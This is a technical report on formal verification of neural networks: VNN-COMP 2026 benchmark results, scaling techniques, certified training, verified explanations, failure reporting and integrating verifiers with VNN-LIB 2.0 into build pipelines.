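A wider input range makes the verifier's approximation of unstable neurons looser and makes more neurons unstable. Suppose a neuron's sum z can vary between −w and w. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the straight line that bounds it from above is at w/2, so doubling w doubles the gap. More neurons become unstable because z can change by more. For example, if z is 1 for the original image and can change by 0.8, the neuron stays positive and needs no approximation, but if z can change by 1.6, the neuron becomes unstable and the verifier may have to split on it.

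A good result can depend on a very narrow range. In the MetaRoom benchmark, classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters have to recognise indoor objects while a robot's camera moves. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 queries and proved 93. But the permitted movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than those of a camera on a moving robot.

Very wide ranges can be easy again, because they contain more counterexamples. One benchmark uses traffic sign classifiers whose weights are all or almost all +1 or −1, with nine images and five radii from 1 to 15. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries and left nine undecided, and no tool proved any of the queries. The times suggest that each group of five results runs from the smallest radius to the largest. If so, eight of the nine undecided queries have the smallest radius, and at larger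 radii α,β-CROWN mostly found a counterexample within a few seconds.

Boeing's object detector fits the same pattern. Venus decided every query at the smallest radius and left the most undecided at the middle one. Queries tend to be hardest near the limit of what the network tolerates, so engineers who want to know exactly where a product stops being reliable will keep encountering difficult ones.

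### The cost of certifying a whole test set

Competition queries are samples, but a company may want a result for every image in its test set. Konstantin Kaulen, the developer of SuperSimple, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers with 10,000 test images each. Only 5% of the 60,000 queries (2,994) timed out at the limit of 1,000 seconds, but these alone used about 830 hours of computing time, or almost five weeks on one machine. Splitting the queries among several machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computing time.

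The undecided queries can also prevent a comparison between two networks. For changes of two brightness steps, the benchmark includes a standard network and a wider version with more neurons per layer:

| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unchanged images | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Proved robust | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Timed out | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Proved robust if every timeout were a proof | 72.62% | 74.61% |

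The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher, but the wider network could be more robust if enough of its undecided images are robust. A developer who uses certified accuracy to choose between them might be choosing the one that is easier to verify.

Kaulen then selected 60 of these queries for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN decided 38, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, so every proof needed more than bound propagation without branching.

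### Faster hardware and tighter bounds

Verifiers have become faster mostly by bounding many cases in parallel on GPUs. The library behind α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass. The top eight tools in 2026 all ran on machines with GPUs.

Running PyRAT on a GPU is faster but weakens its soundness. Computers round the results of calculations, and a small error could make a property that barely fails appear to hold. On an ordinary processor, PyRAT can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the true value always stays between them. Lemesle and colleagues explain that PyRAT cannot control rounding this way on a GPU.

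*Cutting planes* reduce the number of cases by reusing what the verifier has already learned. Take the toy network from the beginning, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, and the property "y is at most 1.5". Let s₁ and s₂ record whether each neuron is on (1) or off (0). Since neither neuron can output more than 1, and a neuron that is off outputs 0,

y ≤ s₁ + s₂.

On its own, this gives only y ≤ 2. But both neurons can be on together only at x = 0, where y is 0 and the property holds. The verifier can therefore rule out that combination by adding the condition s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1, which gives y ≤ 1 and proves the property.

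A cutting plane is a condition that rules out a combination of neuron states. In a large network, a single cutting plane can rule out the same combination in thousands of other cases. α,β-CROWN uses a method called BICCOS to derive cutting planes from branches it has already proved. Cutting planes do not weaken the guarantee, but finding and storing them takes time and memory. The VNN-COMP competition compares whole tools, so its scores do not show how much cutting planes contribute.

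*Clipping* shrinks the input range. Suppose a verifier has shown that y ≤ 1 + x for x between −1 and 1, and is looking for a violation with y above 1.5. Any violation must have x above 0.5, so the verifier can discard three-quarters of the range and compute tighter bounds for the rest. The verifier CORA uses a related procedure that repeatedly encloses the inputs that could still be unsafe. Clipping also keeps the proof sound, but it is likely to help less when thousands of inputs vary. A change in one pixel can then make up for a change in another, so a single condition rarely removes much of any pixel's range.

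### Splitting the model or the proof

If a network does not fit on one GPU, engineers can split it across several. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods used to train large models and tested them on two GPUs in 2026.

Tensor parallelism splits each large calculation across the GPUs. On the network with a billion weights, it cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks, the researchers had to use interval bounds for some inner neurons to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. Those bounds caused the large losses of precision mentioned earlier.

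Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) divides only the stored weights. Before calculating a layer, each GPU collects the missing weights, and it deletes them afterwards. The calculation does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last digit. For a network with d layers of h neurons each, a rough estimate of the peak memory is

- on one GPU: (d + C) · h²
- on each of P GPUs: (d/P + 1 + C) · h²

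Here C is the number of coefficient matrices that CROWN keeps in memory during its backward pass. FSDP does not split these matrices across the GPUs. With d = 4 and C = 4, two GPUs reduce the estimate from 8h² to 7h², and adding more GPUs cannot bring it below 5h². The measured savings were larger than estimated, at 34% to 39% for wide networks.

Those savings almost disappeared in branch and bound, where the slopes take up most of the memory. For the digit classifier, peak memory use was 1,537 megabytes on one GPU and 1,541 megabytes on each of two GPUs. Complete verification of larger networks will therefore require dividing the slopes between GPUs, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin name as the next step.

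Compositional verification divides the proof instead. The verifier cuts the network f into a first part g and a second part h, and looks for a condition M on the values that pass between them. It then proves two smaller statements:

1. For every permitted input x, g(x) satisfies M.
2. For every v that satisfies M, h(v) is acceptable.

Together they prove the property for the whole network, but M is hard to find. In the toy network, let a and b be the outputs of the two ReLUs. If M requires only that each lies between 0 and 1, a + b can equal 2 and the proof of the second part fails. If M also requires that a + b is at most 1, the proof succeeds. An M precise enough to capture such connections between neurons can be as hard to establish as the original property. A failure in the second part may also be a false alarm, because the first part might never produce the values that caused it. The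 developers of NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, have worked on this approach under the name assume-guarantee reasoning.

### Training the network to be verifiable

Certified training makes the query easier by changing the network. The six classifiers in Kaulen's test used a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of two errors:

(1 − w) · (error under attack) + w · (worst error allowed by interval bounds).

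With a small w, training mostly makes the network resist attacks. A larger w pushes the network towards weights for which simple bounds are tight, which makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy.

Verification timed out on 658 images for the standard CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of two brightness steps, but on only 134 for the one trained for eight steps, although its perturbation sets were much wider. The wider sets were easier to verify because the network had been trained for them, but that training also caused the drop in accuracy mentioned earlier.

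The loss is also serious on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and slightly larger images. Two networks trained for a single brightness step classified about 41% and 42% of the images correctly and were provably robust on about 28%. Few products could use a classifier that is wrong more than half the time. Certified training is more realistic where the task is simple enough that a company can give up some accuracy.

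### Statistical guarantees

A company can also give up the claim about every input. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting limits on future results, needs only the ability to run the network. An engineer draws n random inputs from the perturbation set, runs the network on each, and records the smallest margin between the correct class and its strongest competitor. For one more input drawn in the same way,

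P(its margin is below the smallest recorded one) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

If all 999 margins in a sample are positive, the chance that the next random input fails is at most 0.1%. This probability accounts for the randomness in drawing both the first 999 inputs and the new one.

The conformal calculation does not depend on the number of neurons or the network's internal structure, so it scales to any network that a company can run many times. Two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and its successor n2v, offer conformal methods alongside conventional proofs. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's version handles large networks and inputs better but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

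Very small failure rates still need large samples. To show with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one input in a million fails, an engineer needs about 6.9 million random inputs without a single failure. The remaining failures may still be the ones an attacker would look for. The result also depends on how the engineer draws the inputs. Random sampling models sensor noise reasonably well if the sampled noise resembles that of the real sensor. It is a poor model of a person who searches for the worst case, or of a fault that produces the same unusual input every time.

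### What PyRAT needed for industrial images

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry, tested formal methods on image classifiers from its industrial partners. The images measured 224 × 224 pixels, which Lemesle and colleagues say is small for industry. A colour image of that size has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

PyRAT's usual way of representing sets of values makes such images expensive. It describes each value in the network as a zonotope, a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns:

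xᵢ = βᵢ + αᵢ₁e₁ + αᵢ₂e₂ + … + αᵢₘeₘ, with every e between −1 and 1.

Because neurons share the same unknowns, PyRAT can track how their values are related. But each varying input needs its own unknown, and each unstable ReLU adds another. For a layer with as many values as the image, a complete table of coefficients would have about 22.7 billion entries and take up 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. PyRAT can merge unknowns to save memory, which keeps the result sound but makes the bounds looser.

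The developers had to make PyRAT run on GPUs and use less memory to handle the industrial images. The project also trained new classifiers with bound propagation to make them easier to verify. These classifiers reached 95% accuracy, and PyRAT proved local robustness for more than 90% of the test set.

This is one of the most encouraging results for industrial images, and much better than the results for TinyImageNet. However, Lemesle and colleagues describe the perturbation only as small, so the result does not show whether the proofs covered disturbances that matter in the factory or on the road. The project also trained these networks for verification, so a company with an existing classifier would probably have to retrain it first.

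### Object detectors and language models

An object detector has to find objects as well as name them, which makes both the network and the property more complicated. The 2026 competition included a reduced version of YOLOv2, an older model from the YOLO family that Abinsula had considered for its electronic mirror. Its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and limited the images to 52 × 52 pixels. For each image, the network proposes 845 boxes, five for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid.

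α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries and left six undecided. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, this does not require the box to stay in the right place, and it does not rule out additional boxes around objects that do not exist. A driver-assistance system would need both.

In the competition, tools have found counterexamples at full image size but have not produced proofs. One benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million inputs, about as many as a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels. Four tools found a counterexample for each of its six queries. Finding a counterexample requires only running the network and adjusting the input, so tools can still do it at sizes where computing bounds over the whole input range may be infeasible.

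In the competition's main language example, safeNLP, tools verify a small classifier placed after a language model. The benchmark covers two safety tasks, recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical questions. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark shortens to 30, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the result. To create a property, the designers reworded a sentence in several ways, from typing errors to complete paraphrases, and took the smallest box containing the resulting points. The classifier has to give the same answer everywhere in the box.

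α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. Neither result transfers directly to sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof, in turn, does not cover a new paraphrase that falls outside the box, and Sentence-BERT itself remains unverified. The designers suggest using a verified classifier as a filter that screens the input to a larger system, which is a more modest goal than verifying the system.

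Verifiers are much further from handling text-generating models. These models combine the operations that make small vision transformers difficult to verify with far more layers, and each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. It is also hard to specify which of the many possible answers are acceptable. ZonoGPT, which NeuralSAT's developers proposed in 2026, is a step towards computing bounds for large GPT models, the type of transformer behind many chatbots. The 2026 competition had no benchmark for such models.

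## What a failed or undecided check tells an engineer

When a property fails, most verifiers return one input that breaks it, and when time runs out they return nothing. Engineers can't tell from either outcome how to improve the network. Research tools can supply some of the missing information, but doing so usually takes many more queries.

### One input or nothing

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives a typical example, a small network with five inputs and two outputs, where the first output should stay below the second. The verifier returns SAT and the counterexample (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), for which the outputs are 16.2 and 7.4. This result doesn't show whether the input could occur in the product, how many other inputs fail, or why the network fails on this one.

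The counterexample a verifier returns may not be the worst failure. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes early-exit verifiers, which stop at the first counterexample, from optimal verifiers, which find the input that violates the property most. An early-exit verifier may return an input whose score misses its limit by a tiny amount when another input in the same range misses it by much more.

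Unrealistic counterexamples are mostly a problem for properties that cover every possible input. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), one such property required a digit classifier to be confident whenever it predicted a certain class. The counterexamples were often random noise. The researchers then used an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) to restrict the property to images resembling the training data, and the counterexamples became much more meaningful. *VeriFlow* (2024) uses a different kind of model of the data for the same purpose. In both cases the result depends on a second network, as it does when Elbit imitates the sensor's blur. Elbit's queries largely avoid random noise because they start from real recordings and vary only physical quantities.

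### How much of the range fails

NNV can compute the complete set of inputs that violate a property, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Its exact analysis represents inputs as star sets, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define as all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q.

Here c is a fixed centre, each v is a direction in which x can vary, and Pα ≤ q is a list of linear limits on the coefficients α. NNV passes the set through the network layer by layer and splits it whenever a ReLU could be either on or off. The outputs depend on the same coefficients as the inputs, so NNV can translate a condition on the output back into a condition on the input.

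Take the toy network again, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, and the property "y is at most 0.9". A verifier might return x = 1. The exact analysis starts with x = α and splits at zero:

- If α is at least 0, then y = α, and the property fails for x above 0.9.
- If α is below 0, then y = −α, and the property fails for x below −0.9.

The engineer learns that the property fails on 10% of the range, split between its two ends. The single counterexample showed a failure at only one end.

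In the exact method, each split can double the number of sets. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes the method as often infeasible for very large networks or inputs with many dimensions. In a comparison in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), it failed to finish within five hours on 31 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks for one property, even though these networks are tiny.

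Finding only the region around a known counterexample takes less computation. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) keeps every ReLU in the state it has at the counterexample, which makes the network linear and the region easy to calculate. In the toy network, starting from the counterexample x = 1, this finds the region above 0.9 but not the one below −0.9. Finding all the regions takes repeated calls to a verifier.

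An engineer may only need to know what share of the input range fails the check. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) calculates this share by dividing the range into smaller parts and running a verifier on each. The exact method quickly becomes infeasible on real problems, so the paper also gives an approximate version that returns a confidence interval for the share.

An engineer rarely needs any of this for a property with one varying input. For Elbit's query about stronger fires, the engineer could run the detector at 1,000 strengths between 1 and 2 and plot the score. Sampling is enough here because the verifier has already shown that the property fails, so the plot only has to show where and by how much.

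### What an undecided query leaves behind

A verifier that runs out of time has still narrowed down the answer. For a robustness query, bound propagation gives a lower limit L on the smallest margin in the range, and the most successful attack gives an upper limit U:

L ≤ smallest margin ≤ U.

The query is undecided when zero lies between the proved lower bound L and the upper bound U found by the attack. If L is −0.02 and U is 0.8, the proof nearly succeeded and a longer run may complete it. If L is −6 and U is 0.01, the attack nearly succeeded, so a stronger attack is probably the better next step. These are rules of thumb, because a robust network can have a very negative L if the bounds are loose, and a fragile one can have a large U if the attack is weak.

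Branch and bound produces a lower limit for every case it examines. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded these limits while α,β-CROWN ran on image classifiers. As the verifier split a case further, the limit almost always rose towards zero. In four of the five networks, more than 97% of the paths through the search tree had limits that never fell. Ren and colleagues used this pattern to skip cases, which cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

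An engineer could use the same numbers to see how many cases are still open and how far each is from a proof. Their usefulness depends on how the verifier splits the problem into cases. If it divides the input range, an open case might be "strong blur and low intensity", which an engineer can investigate. If it splits on neurons, an open case is only a list of which neurons are on or off.

Refaeli and colleagues respond to timeouts mainly by adjusting the input ranges or the solver's settings. They plan to investigate which inputs and network features make a proof difficult.

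### Which inputs determine the decision

A formal explanation is a set of inputs that is enough to fix the network's decision. As long as these inputs keep their values, changing all the others by up to ε cannot alter the prediction. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute such a set with an ordinary verifier:

1. Rank the inputs, starting with those that seem to affect the prediction least.
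2. Let the next input vary by up to ε, together with all the inputs already found irrelevant, and hold the rest fixed.
3. If the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change, mark the input as irrelevant. Otherwise, add it to the explanation and keep any counterexample.
4. Repeat until every input has a place.

In one example with nine inputs, the verifier finds counterexamples for inputs 4, 5 and 8 and proves the other six irrelevant. The engineer receives the explanation {4, 5, 8} and three counterexamples, each showing how the prediction can change when one of these inputs varies along with irrelevant ones. The set is minimal, meaning no input can be removed from it, but checking the inputs in a different order might have produced a smaller one.

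VeriX needs one query per input, so a small image of a handwritten digit takes 784 queries. On average it took 175 seconds per digit and returned 181 pixels. For traffic signs it took 854 seconds and returned 357 pixels.

Anchors, a popular method without formal guarantees, took 13 and 26 seconds. But when the researchers combined each of its explanations with 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations gave the same prediction every time. This test is stricter than VeriX's own guarantee, which covers only changes of up to 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs. In a separate test, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) found that Anchors and another fast method produced sufficient explanations in at most 25% of cases.

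*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) made VeriX faster by checking inputs in batches and dividing a batch only if its check fails. For one digit-recognition network, the average time fell from 439 to 42 seconds. A better ranking of the inputs also reduced the explanations for one traffic sign network from 569 to 355 pixels.

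One study found that a large explanation can be a sign that the prediction is wrong. For one digit-recognition network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was correct and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence detected wrong predictions with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

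Timeouts make these explanations less informative. VeriX adds an input to the explanation whenever the verifier fails to prove it irrelevant, even if there is no counterexample. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead sort inputs into those proved irrelevant, those shown to matter by a counterexample, and those that remain unknown. Unknown inputs stay free to vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

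They compared both kinds of explanation on a digit network with about 25,000 ReLUs, averaging over ten images:

| | Standard explanation | With a separate "unknown" group |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels shown to matter | 0 | 160 |
| Pixels unknown | 248 | 94 |
| Time per image | 2,690 s | 613 s |

The standard explanation consisted entirely of timeouts. The new method still took almost two hours per image on a larger network for colour photographs.

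An engineer can also apply these methods to a counterexample, since they explain wrong decisions in the same way as correct ones. The explanations are easiest to use when the inputs have names. For Boeing's landing assistant, an explanation might consist of the other vehicle's speed and heading. An explanation for an image is a set of pixels, so a person has to recognise what they show. Wu, Wu and Barrett applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The explanations mostly marked the painted lines, which is reassuring. If they had marked a patch of grass instead, that would have been a reason to check the training data.

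### Which neurons contribute

Engineers can trace part of a failure to individual neurons without a verifier. Elbit's detector ends with a weighted sum of 256 neurons. Let hⱼ(α) be the output of neuron j for a fire of strength α, and wⱼ its weight. Leaving aside any final rescaling, the score changes between strength 1 and strength α by

w₁(h₁(α) − h₁(1)) + … + w₂₅₆(h₂₅₆(α) − h₂₅₆(1)).

An engineer can compute every term by running the network twice. The most negative terms belong to the neurons that lowered the score, and the engineer can then look for other recordings in which these neurons behave the same way.

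This is weaker than finding a faulty line of code, because a neuron has no specification of its own. A neuron may have responded appropriately to a bright cloud while other neurons failed to compensate, and the formula can't distinguish this from a fault in that neuron.

### The largest safe change for each input

Checking robustness at a single radius does not show how close each input is to failing. Two networks may both be robust on 80% of images at a given radius, but one may fail on most of these images if the radius grows slightly. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, therefore measure each input's critical ε, the largest radius for which a verifier can prove robustness. The robustness distribution shows how these values vary over a set of inputs.

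They choose from 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399 and search by repeatedly narrowing the interval. As in Airbus's study of the runway classifier, each result also determines the result for other radii. When two queries run at the same time, the result of one often makes the other unnecessary. If a timeout leaves a gap, they report the largest radius at which the verifier proved robustness.

On 12 small digit classifiers, this took about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time per image, or about 350 hours for 100 images. Timeouts and other errors affected the result for only 61 of 2,301 image-network pairs. For the CIFAR-10 and traffic sign networks tested, however, complete verification required too much computation to produce dependable distributions.

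Comparing critical ε across networks can help an engineer locate the cause of a weakness. An image with a low critical ε on one network usually had a low one on the others too, though the link was weaker for test images than for training images. If several networks have a low critical ε on the same image, the engineer should look at the image, which may be blurred or ambiguous. If only one network does, the problem is more likely to be in that network.

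Bosman and colleagues published their software as VERONA, a Python package that works with several verifiers. A company could use the same kind of search for a physical quantity, such as the thickest fog in which a steering network stays within its limit.

### From a failure to a better network

Elbit has the most developed published process for using failed checks. Its engineers look for background textures or fire patterns that cause the counterexamples, add similar training data and retrain the detector. Refaeli and colleagues do not give results for a retrained detector, so the benefit is still unmeasured.

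An engineer with 877 violations can learn more by grouping them than by studying any single case. The engineer could sort them by terrain, flight and size of the dip, then compare each group's failure rate with the average. If recordings of coastlines failed twice as often as the rest, that would suggest recording more coastlines next. It would not prove that coastlines are the cause, since those recordings may also differ in temperature or viewing angle.

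Repair methods change the network's weights more directly. In counterexample-guided repair, a verifier finds a counterexample. An optimiser then adjusts the weights until the property holds for every counterexample found so far, and the verifier checks again. These steps repeat until the verifier proves the property.

The toy network shows two difficulties in repairing a network after a failed check. Suppose the verifier returns x = 1 as a counterexample to the property "y is at most 0.9". Multiplying the first neuron's output by 0.9 removes this failure, but the next check returns x = −1, and the second neuron needs the same change. Computing the whole violating set would have revealed both failures at the start. The repaired network is y = 0.9|x|, so its output at x = 0.5 has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45, although the original output there already satisfied the property.

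In a real network, such side effects could cause new errors anywhere, so after a repair the engineer has to repeat the ordinary accuracy tests and redo any earlier proofs.

### A failure report for the wildfire detector

The table shows what a useful report could contain when Elbit's detector violates the requirement about stronger fires. All the values are invented.

| Field | Example | Where it can come from today |
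|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A stronger fire must not lower the score | The engineer |
| Result | Violated | Any verifier |
| Counterexample | Strength 1.42, background 731 | Any verifier |
| Size of the failure | Score falls from 0.91 to 0.88 | Two runs of the network |
| Consequence | The alarm still sounds, since the threshold is 0.70 | The engineer, using the product's threshold |
| Extent | Strengths from 1.36 to 1.51 | A plot of the score, or exact analysis if the network is small enough |
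| Proved safe range | Strengths from 1 to 1.35 | Repeated queries |
| Pixels involved | 40 pixels along the edge of a cloud | Research tools such as VeriX; a person has to recognise the cloud |
| Neurons involved | 17 and 203 | A short script |
| Similar failures | 58 other backgrounds with cloud edges | Manual analysis |
| Next step | Add recordings of cloud edges and retrain | The engineer |

For an undecided query, the report would replace the counterexample with the limits L and U and a description of the open cases.

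A verifier fills in only two of the eleven fields. Scripts and research tools can supply several more, but no available tool appears to combine them into one report. The consequence and common cause fields are probably the hardest to automate, because they depend on knowledge that is in neither the network file nor the property file. These two fields also matter most for deciding what to fix first.

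### Whether explanations help engineers

No user study appears to have tested whether formal explanations help engineers who work with neural networks. Wu, Li and colleagues judge explanations by their size and how long they take to generate, and leave the question of whether they are useful to humans for future work.

The closest industrial evidence comes from Bosch, which tested explanations of counterexamples on 13 engineers who knew formal methods. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* concerns model checking, which looks for sequences of events, called counterexamples, that break a system's requirements. The engineers first worked with raw output about an airbag, then with an explanation of a fault in a power steering system. The explanation named the conflicting requirements and components and gave the expected value next to the actual one.

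| Engineers (of 13) who | Raw output | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| found the result easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| identified all the conflicting requirements | 4 | 9 |
| proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

The improvement is large, especially since most of the engineers found the power steering system difficult. But the same people did both tasks in the same order, without a control group, so practice may account for part of it. Two participants said fixing the problem was still hard. The explanation would be harder to write for a neural network, which has no named components or written internal requirements to point to.

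In *Beyond Attribution* (2024), participants used explanations of image recognition networks to reason about how a network would behave. The explanations had no formal guarantees. Sufficient conditions improved the precision of participants' answers by 8.1% and counterfactuals by 14.2%, compared with explanations that only score the importance of parts of an image. This suggests that the kind of information VeriX produces can help people predict a network's behaviour. The study did not test whether a formal guarantee adds to that benefit, or whether engineers fix networks faster with such explanations.

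## Fitting a verifier into an existing development pipeline

Most software teams use automated builds, in which a server assembles the product after every change, runs the tests and rejects the change if a test fails. A verifier could be one of these tests, but no company appears to have published an account of doing this.

Suppose a team has trained a small network in PyTorch, a common training framework, to estimate how many hours a bearing will last from its vibration and temperature. The team wants the build to fail for any version of the network that doesn't meet the requirements.

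### Exporting the network

The team first saves the network as an ONNX file, which describes it as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU. Each verifier supports only some operators, and a single unsupported one can stop the check. Support varies widely among the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe in their account of the 2026 competition. Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Agate, an early prototype, could not process operations whose output size depends on the input. α,β-CROWN also covers transformers, recurrent networks and functions such as the sigmoid.

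Developers often get around a missing operator by changing the network. One competition benchmark comes from a database index that used a tree of networks, where each network's output determined which ran next. Verifiers could not easily handle this switching, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to replace the tree. The lattice networks mentioned earlier contain so many zero weights for a similar reason. They naturally have several parallel paths, which the designers stacked into one fully connected network because many tools accept only that type. In a product, such a change helps only if the company ships the altered network.

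A verifier can also load a file but misread it. According to NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, an engineer importing a network has to state the order of its dimensions, for instance batch, channel, height and width for an image. The wrong order could apply the property's limits to the wrong pixels. To catch export errors, the team can run a few hundred test inputs through both the PyTorch network and the ONNX file and stop the build if the outputs differ noticeably.

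### Writing the property in VNN-LIB 2.0

Until recently, the team would have written its property in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB. Roy and colleagues list four faults of that version:

- It had no formal grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the format.
- A property could concern only one network, with one input and one output.
- A file could not state whether the answer should hold for exact real numbers or for the rounded numbers that computers use.
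- It had no formal semantics, meaning no exact definition of the mathematical question that a file poses. Nobody could therefore prove that a program handled such files correctly.

Developers had to merge two networks into one ONNX file to compare them, so they verified a file that the product would never run. The merge also kept the verifier from using bounds from one network to speed up verification of the other.

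Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025. Suppose the bearing network receives both readings on a scale from 0 to 1, and strong vibration (0.8 or more) must never lead to an estimate above 100 hours. The file describes a counterexample, as in version 1.0:

```
(declare-network bearing
  (declare-input sensors real [2])
  (declare-output life real [1]))

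(assert (>= sensors[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= sensors[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= sensors[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= sensors[1] 1.0))
(assert (> life[0] 100.0))
```

A complete file also starts with a line that gives the VNN-LIB version. The declaration lists the network's input and output with their number types and sizes. The five assertions restrict the vibration, the temperature and the estimate. If no input satisfies all of them, the property is proved.

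The type "real" lets the verifier calculate as if computers did not round. With "float32", the answer would have to hold for the 32-bit numbers that the network uses. Many verifiers cannot guarantee this, so Roy and colleagues introduced "real" to make sure teams know when they are accepting a weaker guarantee.

The last line can cause trouble because it uses "greater than" instead of "at least". The manual for CAISAR, the specification platform from CEA-List, states that Marabou, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN do not accept strict inequalities. CAISAR therefore treats them as non-strict, which its developers call incorrect in general but common practice. In the bearing file, this substitution could produce a false violation at exactly 100 hours but not a false proof, because it only adds possible counterexamples.

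The team supplies the ONNX file when it starts the verifier instead of naming it in the property file. This may be the most useful design choice for an automated build, because the same property file still works after the team retrains or re-exports the network, provided the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

Version 2.0 also allows properties that compare several networks or several runs of one network. The bearing team might require that more vibration never raises the estimate at the same temperature:

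if v′ ≥ v, then f(v′, t) ≤ f(v, t).

This property compares two runs of the same network, so the team declares the network twice and marks the second declaration "equal-to" the first. A similar marker, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as an original and its compressed version. Verifiers can use these markers to transfer bounds from one network to the other.

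### A standard way to start a verifier

Each verifier has had its own commands, so a build script written for one fails with another. In NeVer2's *Command-line interface*, for example, the user names the network, the property and one of two algorithms. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* shows a single command that also takes a data set, a radius and the name of a verifier.

VNN-LIB 2.0 defines a standard command line for starting a verifier and for listing what it supports. The VNN-LIB project collects these lists in a searchable database. Ideally before training a network, a team can look up which registered tools support the network's operators and the arithmetic in the properties it wants to verify.

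The project also provides parsers, the programs that read property files. According to Daggitt, they run between two and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. The VNN-LIB package for Python can convert a property into the form used in earlier competitions, which helps with tools that do not yet support the newer form.

Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick but incomplete. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the version 2.0 files and used the old ones when a file contained a construct they did not recognise. Only six of the 13 tools appear in the extended track's ranking. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027, with its standard command line.

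### Choosing a verifier

If the network is simple enough, the team can choose a verifier by convenience. On the bearing benchmark from Collins Aerospace, seven tools decided all 62 queries, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. They were α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v and nnenum. For a network of this kind, practical differences matter more than a place in the ranking:

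| Tool | Developer | Language | Hardware | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | Python | CPU or GPU | Gurobi for some benchmarks |
| PyRAT | CEA-List | Python | CPU or GPU | CEA's closed licence, free for academic research |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | Python | GPU | Gurobi |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | MATLAB | CPU, with a GPU for conformal methods | MATLAB |
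| n2v | Vanderbilt University | Python | CPU or GPU | None |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | MATLAB | GPU | MATLAB |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | Python | CPU | Gurobi optional |

Gurobi is a commercial optimisation program that several verifiers use for linear and mixed-integer problems. Every build machine that runs such a verifier needs access to a licence, and a check can fail because the licence is unavailable. NNV's competition script avoids this by trying Gurobi first, then the free solver GLPK, then MATLAB's own solver. The build log should record which solver ran, because switching solvers can change the running time.

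Published licence information is not always reliable. The competition's overview lists no external licence for Bright or Vibecheck, but the developers' entries for both tools mention Gurobi. PyRAT's free licence covers only academic research, so a company would need an agreement with CEA. That agreement might also bring support, since Lemesle and colleagues mention several collaborations with industrial partners. A company that downloads a university's tool may instead depend on a few researchers for help.

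A company can compare tools on its own network before committing to one. The competition organisers have published their evaluation platform, which runs verifiers inside a Docker container (an isolated software environment) on an ordinary server. Entrants had to supply scripts that install and run their tools automatically. These scripts are a good starting point, although α,β-CROWN's developers ask users to use the main version of the tool unless they are reproducing the competition results.

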